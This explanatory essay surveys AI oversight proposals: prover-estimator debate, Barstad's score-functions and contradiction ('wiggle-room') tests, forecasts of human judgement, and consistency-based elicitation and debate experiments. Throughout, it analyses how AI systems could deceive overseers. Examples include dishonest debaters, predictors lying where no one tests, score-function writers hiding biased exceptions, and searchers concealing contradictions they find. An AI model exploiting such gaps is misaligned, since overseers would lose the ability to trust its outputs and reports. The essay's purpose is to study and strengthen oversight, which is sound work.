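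Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to obfuscation by changing the opponent's task. In their prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, divides a claim into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.

After the prover divides that claim in turn, the estimator gives probabilities for the parts. These imply a new probability for the claim, and the prover earns points if the change is in the direction it predicted. For example, if the estimator had given 0.6, the prover marked this as too low, and the new probabilities imply 0.8, then the prover gains 0.2 on average, multiplied by a weight that grows each round. The estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

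In the prime number example, the dishonest prover might start by claiming that each of ten large intervals contains no factor. The estimator knows that exactly one does, so it gives each claim a probability of 0.9 and the original claim a probability of 0. The prover picks an interval and divides it into ten, and each smaller claim gets 0.99. The prover can't tell which probabilities are wrong any better than the estimator can, so it has no reliable way to earn points. Under these rules, the side that made the argument loses when neither side can find the flaw.

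An honest prover can beat a dishonest estimator because it knows the answers. An estimator that gives a true claim a low probability must either keep lying until the human judgement exposes it or change its estimates and lose points for inconsistency. The weights grow so that an estimator caught late loses more points than it gained from all its earlier lies.

This works only if the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most

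ρ × ε

where ρ is a fixed number, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ε is 1/4, the conclusion fails with probability 1, and ρ is 4. An argument that needs every one of 100 steps to be right has a ρ of 100, since a single error, equally likely to be in any step, always ruins it.

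Long proofs are therefore a bad fit even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Barstad similarly prefers conclusions that can be supported in several separate ways.

The guarantee also requires the honest prover to be able to answer every smaller claim it makes. If it can't, or if it can find only unstable arguments, it may lose while telling the truth. A dishonest prover gains nothing from this, because the guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability. The method is designed to reject some true arguments to avoid accepting false ones.

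The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, as long as each claim has few parts. But the proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The result also concerns average performance, so some verdicts could still be wrong. The theory is still changing, and the July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

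The most important assumption for Barstad's purposes is that the human judgement in the last round is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future work. Their method reduces a large question to a small one that a person can settle. Because it assumes that people settle the small one well, it helps to combine good judgements but not to find them.

It does weaken the circularity objection in one respect. Nobody has to trust the estimator's aims, because the rules reward it for probabilities that the prover can't fault. The estimator is also useful even if it can't locate the flaw.

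### Forecasts about text that nobody should read

A second difficulty, which Barstad called a conundrum, is that the forecasts of human judgement must be accurate for AI-written steps that may be unsafe to show to anyone.

Barstad points out that people can test a forecast of someone's answer by asking that person the question. They could begin with steps that humans wrote, then use AI-written steps that seem harmless, such as plain mathematics. The reviewers could live and work somewhere isolated for a limited period, with no internet access and little contact with the people running the AI. Some material would still be too risky to show to anyone.

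He proposes to get the forecasts from contests he calls **Bayes-games**, in which two AIs bet on what a particular person will answer. A confident bet earns more if right and loses more if wrong, and each AI can bet against any of the other's forecasts that it predicts are wrong. If bad forecasts are rare, a rival rewarded for finding them may do so sooner than random testing would.

Barstad gives no formula for the points, but a standard rule shows how such bets can reward honesty. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that the person gives. Suppose a reviewer agrees with a certain kind of step 90% of the time. A forecast of 0.9 scores −0.33 on average, while an overconfident forecast of 0.99 scores −0.47 and an underconfident one of 0.7 scores −0.44. The forecaster gets its best average score by reporting the true figure, even if it aims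 to mislead people.

But a bet can be settled only if someone learns the answer. If no reviewer will ever see a step, every forecast about it gets the same score, so a predictor that can recognise such steps loses nothing by lying about them. Barstad accepts that AIs might be able to guess which steps people won't test, perhaps with high confidence.

His main answer is to have the AIs submit short forecasting programs instead of separate forecasts. He compares this to a program that calculates the area of a square, which people test only on sides between 3.2 and 4.77. If an AI wanted people to believe that a square with sides of 10 has an area of 43, it could add an exception for that case and still pass every test. But the exception would make its program longer than an honest rival's, and it would lose points.

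People could also check whether the programs are accurate only where the AIs expect them to be tested. They could tell the AIs that testing will cover only a narrow range, then test the forecasts on held-back cases outside it that are safe to test. In a more elaborate version of the game, the AIs would also have to forecast other measurements of the person answering, such as video, eye movements or brain scans, which would give a rival many more chances to catch a false account of how people reason. Barstad would also build predictors in different ways and rely on them only where they agree.

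These methods work best against an exception that someone has deliberately hidden in a program, and are weaker when the simplest program that fits the safe cases is wrong about the others. For example, a program might predict that reviewers agree with steps that are valid and clearly written. That prediction could be accurate for every step people have seen but fail for text that changes how they think. No one would have hidden anything in the program, and an honest rival might submit the same one.

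Holding out some safe cases wouldn't expose this either, because it tests only whether forecasts carry over from one kind of safe text to another. People withhold the remaining text because it might affect readers in ways that safe text doesn't, and for the same reason the forecasts may not carry over to it.

A more accurate predictor wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If a step would manipulate its readers into agreeing, an accurate predictor will predict that they agree. The score-function then has to give that agreement no weight, which it can do only if some other signal reveals the manipulation.

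### Whether the circle returns

The predictor is also an AI that people rely on, so an objector can again argue that anyone who trusts an AI to forecast human judgement could trust it to answer the question. This argument fails for steps that people can show to reviewers, because the bets give people a reason to believe the forecasts whatever the predictor's aims are. A good record at forecasting people's answers also doesn't show that the same AI would answer honestly about a chip.

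Random checks can extend this to many steps that nobody reads. Suppose people show reviewers a random 1% of all steps. If the predictor distorts 100 forecasts, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will be tested. Because people choose the steps after the predictor has made its forecasts, it can't limit its distortions to the untested ones. But this works only if every step could be chosen. If people leave out steps that look dangerous, the predictor may be able to identify which ones are exempt.

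The circularity partly returns for those exempt steps, because people have to assume that the predictor works there as it does elsewhere. They would make the same kind of assumption if they trusted a direct answer because the AI had done well on easy questions. The assumption about the predictor is smaller, since it concerns how a person would react to one short step rather than whether an entire plan is safe.

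Barstad can make it smaller still by allowing only steps that closely resemble ones people have already reviewed safely. This reduces reach, the range of questions for which at least one answer can get a high score from the score-function. A proof about an ordinary program might satisfy such a rule, but an argument that depends on concepts no human has used before probably wouldn't.

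## Testing an evaluator for contradictory conclusions

Barstad's second reply to the circularity objection is a test that people can run on any score-function. They ask the builders for their best argument for a claim, and then for their best argument against it. If the score-function passes both, people know it is faulty, even if they don't know which conclusion is false.

### Wiggle-room and reach

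A score-function that passes arguments on both sides of a claim has **wiggle-room**. Write S(N) for the score of a network N, t for the pass mark and ¬P for the denial of a claim P. The score-function has wiggle-room on P if there are networks N and M such that

N concludes P, M concludes ¬P, S(N) ≥ t and S(M) ≥ t.

Its **reach** is the range of claims on which at least one side has a network that passes.

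Suppose people choose 1,000 claims. A passing network exists for the true side of 700 of them and for the false side of 50, and both sides pass on 30. Reach is then 720 claims (700 + 50 − 30), and there is wiggle-room on 30. If the builders search well enough, people can count the 720 and the 30. They want to know how many false conclusions can pass, which is 50 here, but they can't count those without an answer key. They know only that there are at least 30, because every contradiction includes a false conclusion.

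A score-function that fails every network has no wiggle-room but is useless, so people have to reward reach as well. They also have to choose the claims themselves, since a writer free to choose could score high on reach with sums like 2 + 3 = 5. Barstad expects low wiggle-room and high reach to conflict. If a score-function allows only precisely defined terms, for example, builders will find it harder to argue for contradictory conclusions, but also harder to argue for anything outside mathematics and computer science. He thinks low wiggle-room may be achievable only in fields like those.

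In his more abstract notes, Barstad sometimes uses a relative pass mark, such as 80% of the best score any output could get. This matters because if a score-function gives every network zero, every network reaches 80% of the best score, so the useless score-function has as much wiggle-room as possible instead of none.

A program can easily recognise a contradiction when one conclusion is the other with "it is not the case that" in front. But conclusions can also conflict as a group when no two of them contradict each other. For example, a score-function might pass networks for A, for "if A then B" and for "not B". Barstad suggests a contest for such cases. One AI receives a passing network built by another and merges it with a network of its own. It wins if the merged network contains high-scoring conclusions that contradict each other, at least one of them from the network it received.

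Whether this contest finds a contradiction depends on how the score-function combines the scores of individual steps. If a network gets the score of its weakest step, merging two passing networks produces another passing network. The networks for A and "if A then B" can then be merged into one for B, which directly contradicts "not B". If the score-function multiplies scores instead, two networks at 0.96 merge into one at about 0.92, which is below a pass mark of 0.95. The three original conclusions then all pass, and the contest finds no contradiction. That may be acceptable, because three claims can each be 96% likely without all being true, but anyone who relies on all three will be relying on at least one falsehood.

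### Program F again

The argument that program F never returns a negative number passed with a score of 0.98. Now suppose the programmer wrote F in a language such as Java, whose standard integers take up 32 bits and can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. When a result is too large, the computer subtracts 4,294,967,296 (2³²) until it fits, without giving a warning. A second builder, asked to argue against the claim, submits this network.

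| Step | Content | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F uses 32-bit integers, which wrap around when a result exceeds 2,147,483,647. | 0.97 |
| 2 | In ordinary arithmetic, 50,000 × 50,000 + 1 = 2,500,000,001. | 0.99 |
| 3 | This exceeds the limit, and subtracting 4,294,967,296 leaves −1,794,967,295. | 0.99 |
| 4 | From steps 1, 2 and 3 it follows that F can return a negative number. | 0.98 |

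This network scores 0.97, the score of its weakest step, so both networks pass. Choosing the higher score would be a mistake, because the network with the false conclusion scores 0.98.

The reviewers who agreed that x\*x is never negative were thinking of ordinary whole numbers. They would have been right about a language like Python, whose integers have no fixed size limit. Trying F on a few inputs probably wouldn't have revealed their mistake, since F gives the expected result for every whole number from −46,340 to 46,340. The search finds the problem because a builder earns points for finding it.

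The writer now has to repair the score-function. One repair is to fail any network with an arithmetic step that doesn't state the type of number. The first network breaks this rule in steps 2 and 3. Its builder can rewrite step 2 as "x\*x is never negative when x is a 32-bit integer", but reviewers will mostly disagree with that step because it makes them think about 32-bit integers. The second network still passes. Other repairs also remove the contradiction.

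| Added rule | "F never returns a negative number" | "F can return a negative number" | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Arithmetic steps must state the type of number | Fails | 0.97 | No |
| No conclusion may contain the word "negative" | Fails | Fails | No |
| No conclusion may contain the word "can" | 0.98 | Fails | No |

The ban on "negative" is wrong because it rejects a sound argument for a reason unrelated to its quality. People can detect the damage because the score-function no longer reaches any conclusion about F's sign. The ban on "can" is worse because it leaves only the false conclusion. On F, this ban has exactly the same reach and lack of wiggle-room as the good rule.

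Such crude rules would soon fail. A builder could bring back the contradiction by writing "F's result is sometimes below zero", which contains neither banned word. A writer that wanted to protect a false conclusion would need a rule that recognised it in any wording. Whether people can prevent such rules is a separate question.

### Using the test as a measure

*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* proposes searching for contradictions before AIs have any part in designing the scoring. Barstad thinks the search might first show that mathematicians can be convinced of "pretty much anything". He would still find this useful, because people could then add one rule at a time, repeat the search, and see whether contradictions become harder to find.

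Some of Barstad's rules concern the reviewers' working conditions. Reviewers might judge only one step per sitting to avoid fatigue, think for a minimum time, read a reminder of common mistakes with that kind of step, or have high blood sugar. The predictors would forecast the reviewers' answers under each condition, so people could test many combinations without calling the reviewers back each time. He doesn't expect any single rule to eliminate wiggle-room, but hopes that a combination will.

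To measure progress before then, he suggests counting how many steps a builder needs to reach a contradiction. If the shortest contradiction used to take 12 steps and now takes 4,000, the rules are probably having some effect. However, long contradictions are harder to find, so the builders may have missed a shorter one. The chosen rules might also just happen to suit the claims used in the search, so people would have to keep some claims back and run a final search on those.

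The test can also catch an argument that looks right at every step, such as the false argument that a number is prime because none of 100 intervals contains a factor. A builder arguing the opposite can run the Miller–Rabin test and write a short, sound argument that the number isn't prime. Both arguments pass under the weakest-step rule, so people learn that the score-function is faulty even though they can't locate the faulty step.

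This test relies on the true conclusion having a good argument that reviewers can follow. If it has none, only the false conclusion passes, and the search finds no contradiction. The test is therefore weakest on questions whose true answers are hard to explain.

### Consistent and wrong

johnswentworth put this objection to Barstad directly, pointing out that a score-function can avoid rewarding contradictions without rewarding truth. Barstad agreed that low wiggle-room is necessary but not sufficient.

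If a score-function tracks good human judgement so well that it passes no false conclusions, then it passes no contradictions either, but the reverse does not hold. If a score-function passes 700 true conclusions and no false ones, replacing each of those conclusions with its denial gives a new score-function that passes 700 false conclusions and no true ones. The new score-function still has a reach of 700 and no wiggle-room.

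Barstad imagines asking an AI for a list of whole numbers whose product is 97, and treating the list as an argument that 97 is not prime. As he words it, the list "1, 97" meets the requirement, so the AI can successfully argue for a false conclusion. Testing for contradictions would not catch this error, because a list of factors can't be used to argue that a number is prime. A format that lets builders argue only one side always passes the test, even if it approves false conclusions.

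Barstad names two ways, besides tracking good judgement, for a score-function to have low wiggle-room. One is to do its own reasoning, in which case it might work out which conclusion to favour and then pass only arguments for that one. If its reasoning is good, the conclusions may be true, but relying on them would mean accepting a direct answer. The other is **hardcoded bias**, a part of the score-function that favours particular conclusions regardless of the quality of the argument, like the ban on "can". Hardcoded bias covers only the conclusions that the writer foresaw, whereas a score-function that reasons could also favour particular conclusions on new questions.

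Barstad's list leaves out stable human error. Suppose the reviewers had never heard of integers that wrap around, and so rejected step 1 of the second network. Only the false argument about F would then have passed, even though the score-function did no reasoning and contained no bias. He can reply that a builder would look for another way to persuade them, such as running F(50,000) and pointing to the output. That reply works for programs that people can run safely, but not for mistakes that no safe experiment would expose.

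### When the search finds nothing

A single contradiction shows that a score-function is faulty, provided both conclusions use their terms in the same sense. A search that finds none is informative only to the extent that the searchers were able and willing to find one.

Suppose a score-function has wiggle-room on 1% of claims, and people search 300 randomly chosen claims for contradictions. If they find every contradiction, there is about a 5% chance that they will report none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If they find one in ten, the chance rises to 74% (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If they hide what they find, the chance is 100%. A report of no contradictions would look the same to the people in charge in all three cases.

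People could estimate the searchers' ability by giving them score-functions with planted contradictions. This would expose a weak searcher, but not necessarily an unwilling one, which could report the planted contradictions and withhold the others if it could tell them apart.

Barstad proposes using competition to deal with searchers that are unwilling to expose contradictions. A searcher gains points for exposing a contradiction and the writer loses points, so a searcher that keeps quiet gives up points. But this deters only an AI that wants the highest score on every request. When an imaginary critic asks how people would obtain such AIs, Barstad leaves it "as an exercise to the reader". He acknowledges that training might get stuck and never produce them.

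Competition also weakens if the writer and the searchers are copies of one model, because they may have the same blind spots. If they have aims beyond their scores, they may share those aims too. Results from several searchers trained in different ways would be stronger evidence than results from a thousand copies of one searcher.

A full search also takes a lot of computation, since the builders have to construct a long argument for each side of every claim. Barstad would reduce this by having AIs bet on the outcome. One might bet that it has at least a 99.97% chance of building a network that scores 88.2 or more for a certain claim, and others could bet against it. People would then run the full search on only some of the claims. A sealed computer can settle these bets, so nobody has to read the arguments, as someone would to settle forecasts of a reviewer's answers. People can therefore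 settle a random sample of all the bets, although the scores still depend on the predictors.

Even if the searchers are able and willing, a failed search shows only that they couldn't find a contradiction. If people then use the score-function on arguments from a more capable builder, that builder may find one.

### Consistency as a guide to truth

Researchers have used consistency to get true answers from language models without a separate score-function. The early work had the same problem, that answers can be consistent without being true.

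In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. They turned each question into two opposite statements and trained a small detector to give the statements probabilities p and q, without telling it which was true. Training reduced

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second part is zero when either probability is 0, which stops the detector from answering 0.5 to everything. On average, the detector was slightly more accurate than the model's own answers.

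Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that any property belonging to exactly one statement in each pair, not just truth, makes this formula zero. If a character in the text agrees with one statement and rejects the other, a detector for the character's opinion gets a perfect score. When the researchers added distractions like this to the questions, the method often produced a detector for the distraction instead of the answer. The formula also gives the same result if the detector swaps true and false throughout.

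Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that are consistent with each other and that also make each other predictable. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. For each question, the researchers hide its label, show the model all the other questions with their labels, and measure how much probability the model gives to the hidden one. The score for the whole set is

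U = α × (sum of the logarithms of these probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A set scores well if the model can see a single idea behind the labels, such as "this solution is mathematically correct".

Predictability alone would favour giving every answer the same label. The researchers therefore count it as a contradiction when two different answers to one problem are both labelled true. Taken literally, this rule still permits labelling every answer false, which corresponds to a score-function that approves nothing. The search evidently didn't choose that labelling, since the resulting labels were accurate.

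The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. Penalising contradictions still left many in place, so the researchers added a step that repairs each contradiction before a new label is accepted or rejected. Without this step, a correct label might be rejected only because it contradicted a group of wrong ones.

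The method matched training on the official answers in two tests, one on judging solutions to school mathematics problems and the other on common misconceptions. In a third, which compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers initially thought the results were too good to be true, so they removed the official labels from the files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and another model.

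The misconceptions test is the most relevant to oversight. Labels that followed popular belief would also share a single idea, yet the method recovered the true answers. This is some evidence that a model's most coherent set of answers needn't match what a typical person would say. The evidence is weaker because the benchmark dates from 2021, so the model tested, Llama 3, may have seen discussions of its questions.

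A fourth test used questions that people answer badly. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five people labelled some of the same pairs without ever contradicting themselves, but they were right only 60% of the time on the test questions and 53.8% on the training questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The unsupervised method reached about 80%, the same as training on the true answers. The only possible contradiction was to say that each post was more likely than the other to be the man's, which is easy to avoid, so labels can pass this check and still be barely more accurate than guessing.

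Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method was bound to fail. They defined good poems as those that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The labels they wanted were perfectly consistent, but nothing in the question indicated that the sun mattered, and it has little to do with the model's own idea of a good poem. Searching for coherent labels finds the idea that comes most naturally to the model, which is not guaranteed to be the one people meant.

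Finally, the researchers used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The reward model they used as a judge scored this assistant about as high on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding, where people can often check the answers.

Later theory supports a limited role for coherence. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as how probable a model finds its own behaviours taken together, and relates debate, repeated self-training and internal coherence maximization to the search for it. More coherent sets of answers have shorter descriptions. A set with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits to specify, while one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The paper recommends using coherence to choose among sets of answers that fit the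 labels people can supply, with the pretrained model used to measure probability. It argues that a pretrained model gives the best worst-case guarantee of any measure people could practically obtain.

On this account, the coherence stage needs no supervision, but other stages do, so people still have to supply some of the labels. The best measure available may also give a popular mistake a higher probability than a surprising truth, and coherence would then favour the mistake.

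These experiments partly support the objection, because they got good direct answers without a writer, a builder or a score-function. But the researchers needed an answer key to tell that the answers were good. The pretrained models also weren't competing for a score, whereas Barstad's builders and writers would be looking for labels and arguments that pass whether or not they are true.

### How far judges can be led to the wrong side

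Experiments with human and AI judges measure something close to wiggle-room. In a set-up called consultancy, researchers assign an AI one of two answers to a question, sometimes the wrong one, and the AI tries to persuade a judge who knows less than it does. The judge acts as the evaluator, and a judge who would accept whichever answer the AI was assigned has wiggle-room on that question.

The success rates on the two sides give a lower limit. If a consultant wins on a share r of questions when it argues for the right answer and on a share w when it argues for the wrong one, it can win from both sides on a share of at least

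r + w − 1.

For example, if r is 0.9 and w is 0.4, the judge is right 75% of the time when the researchers assign the sides at random, but the consultant can lead the judge to either answer on at least 30% of the questions.

The experiment on models trained for human approval can be interpreted the same way. On questions that the reading model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted about two-thirds of its post-training answers. If they would also have accepted good arguments for the right answers to half of those questions, they had wiggle-room on some of them, meaning they would have accepted either a wrong answer or the right one.

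Letting a second AI argue the other side can help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a story and showed the judges only the quotations that the debaters chose. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the AI judges' accuracy, which is encouraging for oversight of stronger systems.

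Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Debate did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks where both had the same information. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiments, who saw an AI argue for both verdicts, did no better than people without help.

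A debate judge has to choose one side, so contradictory conclusions can't both win a single debate. The judge can still choose the wrong side, so the researchers needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy. Barstad's test evaluates the two arguments separately and allows both to pass, which shows that the evaluator is faulty if it happens, even when nobody can answer the question.

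## Ruling out evaluators that are consistent but biased

A score-function that bans the word "can" accepts the false claim about program F and rejects the true one, yet a search for contradictions on F finds none. Barstad wants such rules to hurt a writer's score more than they help it. People would set limits under which the easiest way for a writer to avoid contradictions is to identify good human judgement, and writers would compete for the highest score within those limits.

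If his proposal works, premise 2 of the circularity objection is false. People could rely on a score-function because it won the contest, even if its writer would have preferred to cheat. But the proposal works only if tracking good judgement is the easiest way to win.

### Five limits and what they block

Barstad lists five kinds of limit, and each makes up for a weakness in the others.

The simplest restriction is a low maximum length for the program, with extra points for staying well below it. This leaves no room for a long list of favoured conclusions, or for reasoning about chip design. People can also limit the program's computing time, since a short program that ran for a year could search for its own proofs.

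A program that short can't judge an argument either, so Barstad lets it call outside systems, especially the predictors, without counting their code towards its length. Asking what a careful human reviewer would think of a step might then take one line, while checking whether the step is true would still take far more code than the limit allows.

But a writer that could ask the predictors anything would bring the bias back. It could ask whether a reviewer would say that a step supports the chip's safety, and mark down every step that gets a "no". People therefore restrict the questions. In the comments under johnswentworth's essay, Barstad suggests capping the number at, say, 40, perhaps all from a list that people have approved. Alternatively, writers could propose their own questions, and the predictors would forecast whether reviewers would find those questions more suspicious than the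 approved ones.

He defends the cap by arguing that a biased question takes up a place that a general one could fill. To remove contradictions across thousands of subjects, a score-function needs general questions, such as whether a term is ambiguous. A question aimed at one conclusion does almost nothing for the other subjects, so it can't replace a general one. The argument works only if the cap is close to the number of questions that a good score-function requires. If 30 would do and the cap is 40, the writer has room for ten biased questions. Nobody knows the right number in advance, so people would have to reward writers for using fewer questions and let competition find it.

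People can also decide which parts a writer may build the program from. Barstad compares these parts to regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. One part might take the lowest of several forecasts, and another might fail a step whose forecast is below some value. If no part looks for particular words, the writer can't ban the word "can". A looser version allows other code but penalizes its length more heavily.

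Finally, people hide the argument's conclusion from every part of the program, for example by supplying only a summary of each network. Barstad suggests measuring how much of the program is blind to the conclusion. People could give an AI exactly what one part receives and have it guess which side the network argues for. That part is blind if the AI does no better than chance, whereas an AI that is right 90% of the time shows that the input reveals the conclusion.

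Some biases will be hard to remove. An argument that a chip contains a back door may need only three steps, because it can point to the back door, while an argument that the chip contains none has to cover the whole design and may need three million. A rule that marks down long arguments therefore favours the conclusion that there is a back door, even though the rule is sensible and its writer may not have intended this.

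### What an exception costs

Barstad's example of a program that computes the area of a square shows why he expects biased programs to be more complex. People can test the program only on sides between 3.2 and 4.77, and its writer wants it to return 43 for a side of 10, instead of the correct 100. In this table, s is the side length, and every program gives the right area for every side people can test.

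| Program | Characters | Area for a side of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| `return s*s` | 10 | 100 |
| `return 43 if s==10 else s*s` | 27 | 43 |
| `return s*s%57` | 13 | 43 |
| `return s*s%56` | 13 | 44 |

The 27-character program has to contain both the honest calculation, which gives correct areas for the tested sides, and the exception. If brevity earns points, the honest program scores higher because it is 17 characters shorter.

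The 13-character programs show that an exception can take far fewer characters than it seems to need. The symbol % gives the remainder after a division, and 100 divided by 57 leaves 43. Tested sides have areas below 23, so taking the remainder doesn't change them. This lie is cruder because it gives wrong areas for every side above about 7.5, but none of those sides can be tested. It is still longer than the honest program, but by only three characters. People therefore can't rely on a generous length limit to keep exceptions out, and need writers to compete for the shortest program.

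Barstad makes the same argument with an analogy. A bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons is presumably harder to make than one that never leaks, especially if no part of the bowl can detect what day it is. He would also let a rival win points by showing that a simpler program changes only a few conclusions, which suggests that the extra code was included for those few.

Barstad also suggests having one body of code do several jobs, some of which people can test completely. Similarly, it is harder for a carmaker to make a car fail under very specific conditions if its parts are also used in other, thoroughly tested vehicles.

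All this assumes that the truth is more regular than the lie. It often is, but an exception is a program that decides whether a year y is a leap year, when people can test it only on the years 1901 to 2099. The program `return y%4==0` takes 13 characters and is right for all of those years, but wrong for years such as 1900 and 2100. The full rule excludes years that end a century unless they are divisible by 400, and `return y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)` takes 40 characters.

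Both programs get every tested year right, since 2000 was a leap year. The short one leaves out the rule about centuries, so it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, but it wins because it is 27 characters shorter. The challenge for needless code would penalize the correct program too, because removing that rule changes the answer for only 3 years in every 400. Holding back some of the testable years wouldn't help, since the short program is right about all of them.

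Barstad's wording allows for such cases, since he says only that the shortest program is "sometimes" a general one. He would have AIs propose rules for predicting when brevity can be trusted, and score those rules on their simplicity and on how often they wrongly approve. That could help if the cases have something in common. But the leap-year problem can also arise for human judgement. If people judge a kind of step reliably except in one unusual situation, a score-function that ignores the exception will be shorter than one that allows for it.

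### Setting two score-functions against each other

People can test the limits they set on score-functions without knowing which conclusions are true. They ask the AIs for two score-functions, each within the limits and free of contradictions, where one passes an argument for a claim P and the other passes an argument for ¬P. If the AIs can produce such a pair, the limits have **higher-level wiggle-room**, meaning that whoever writes the score-function can obey every limit and still choose which side wins.

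Barstad states the test using two sets. S contains every score-function that would score highly under the rules, and A contains every argument network that at least one member of S would score highly. The rules fail if A contains networks for contradictory conclusions.

The area programs are a small example. A limit of 13 characters allows both the program that returns 43 and the one that returns 44. The two answers contradict each other, so people learn that the limit is too loose, even if none of them can multiply 10 by 10. Lowering the limit to 12 excludes both programs.

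To see what kind of bias could escape the test, write c(P) for the length of the shortest score-function that obeys the other limits, has no contradictions of its own and supports P. Write c(¬P) for the shortest that supports ¬P, and L for the length limit. A contradiction appears when

c(P) ≤ L and c(¬P) ≤ L.

If P is false, it passes unnoticed only when

c(P) ≤ L < c(¬P).

A score-function can support ¬P by tracking good judgement or by being biased towards ¬P, and c(¬P) is the length of the shorter one. A false P goes unnoticed only if both are over the length limit and a score-function that supports P is within it, so the one that supports P must be shorter than both. If score-functions biased towards P and ¬P are equally long, any limit that admits one admits the other, and a good enough search will find the contradiction.

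Barstad reaches the same conclusion in his reply to johnswentworth. If a leaking bowl is only as simple as a sound one, AIs could make both, which would reveal the fault. The fault can therefore stay hidden only if the leaking bowl is simpler.

In the next table, P is false. A score-function that relies on careful reviewers takes 300 characters, and adding an exception for one claim takes 40 more. These lengths are invented.

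| Case | Shortest that supports P | Shortest that supports ¬P | Limit | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judge correctly, loose limit | 340 | 300 | 350 | Both, so the search finds a contradiction |
| Reviewers judge correctly, tight limit | 340 | 300 | 310 | Only the truth |
| Reviewers accept neither side, loose limit | 340 | 340 | 350 | Both, so the search finds a contradiction |
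| Reviewers accept neither side, tight limit | 340 | 340 | 310 | Neither |
| Reviewers all make the same mistake, tight limit | 300 | 340 | 310 | Only the falsehood |

Barstad also gives a reason to trust agreement when the test finds no contradiction. If people have grounds to believe that at least one permitted function is reliable, and all the permitted functions give the same output, that output must be right, even if nobody knows which function is the reliable one.

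Barstad expects permitted score-functions to agree more and more as people tighten the limits. If his assumptions are wrong, he writes, AIs will instead be able to argue both sides of various claims. He would prefer people to try many combinations of limits and look for patterns across them, rather than depend on a single set. Experiments could therefore refute his claim that good judgement is the easiest route. Agreement would support the claim less strongly than disagreement would undermine it, because score-functions that share a mistake also agree.

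### A mistake that every reviewer makes

The test misses the case in the last row of the table. Suppose every reviewer accepts the step "a control system that has passed every test for ten years has no hidden fault". An argument that a certain system is safe depends on this step, but the system has a hidden fault. The only arguments that would reveal the fault use ideas that reviewers reject or can't follow.

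A score-function that simply relies on careful reviewers passes the false argument without needing an exception, because the reviewers make the mistake. To support the truth, a writer would have to add code that overrides the reviewers on this point, and the limits are meant to keep such code out. Supporting the falsehood therefore takes less code than supporting the truth or building in a bias towards it, so the falsehood meets the condition for passing unnoticed.

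Loosening the limits doesn't solve this. With 350 characters, a writer could add an exception in favour of the truth, and the search would report a contradiction. But it would also report contradictions on claims that reviewers judge correctly, because adding an exception there takes the same 40 characters. People couldn't tell the reviewers' real mistake from the false alarms.

In the bowl analogy, the potter has used a glaze that dissolves in vinegar. This took no more work than using a sound glaze, and nobody who fills the bowl only with water will discover the flaw.

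The ordinary test for wiggle-room will still expose some shared mistakes. If reviewers would accept even one argument that reveals the truth, such as the result of running F(50,000), a builder can look for that argument, and the score-function will fail the test.

Mistakes also tend to lead to other mistakes about claims that people can test. A reviewer who misunderstands integers, or a rule of logic, will be wrong about many things that a computer can check. Barstad expects a score-function to face arguments about an enormous number of programs and experiments.

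This is a good answer for mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning. It is much weaker for mistakes about how a superintelligence would behave in circumstances that have never arisen, since few consequences of such a mistake would be safe to check beforehand. Unfortunately, questions about such behavior are among those for which people would most want Barstad's scheme.

A writer might know a short general rule that exposes the mistake. For example, people who have investigated accidents might be slightly less confident than others in the step about control systems. A score-function could then discount the step without an exception for this claim, so it could favor the truth and still be short. But the writer can use this rule only if the approved questions ask about confidence and the score-function is allowed to consider reviewers' experience. People decide both, and they may share the mistake.

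### The exchange with johnswentworth

Barstad set out many of these limits while replying to johnswentworth, whose essay complained that existing proposals ignored the main bottleneck. johnswentworth thought the bottleneck was that the people asking for help don't understand what they need or which questions to ask. Barstad said his proposal addressed this. johnswentworth skimmed it and raised objections in two short comments, but didn't respond to Barstad's long replies.

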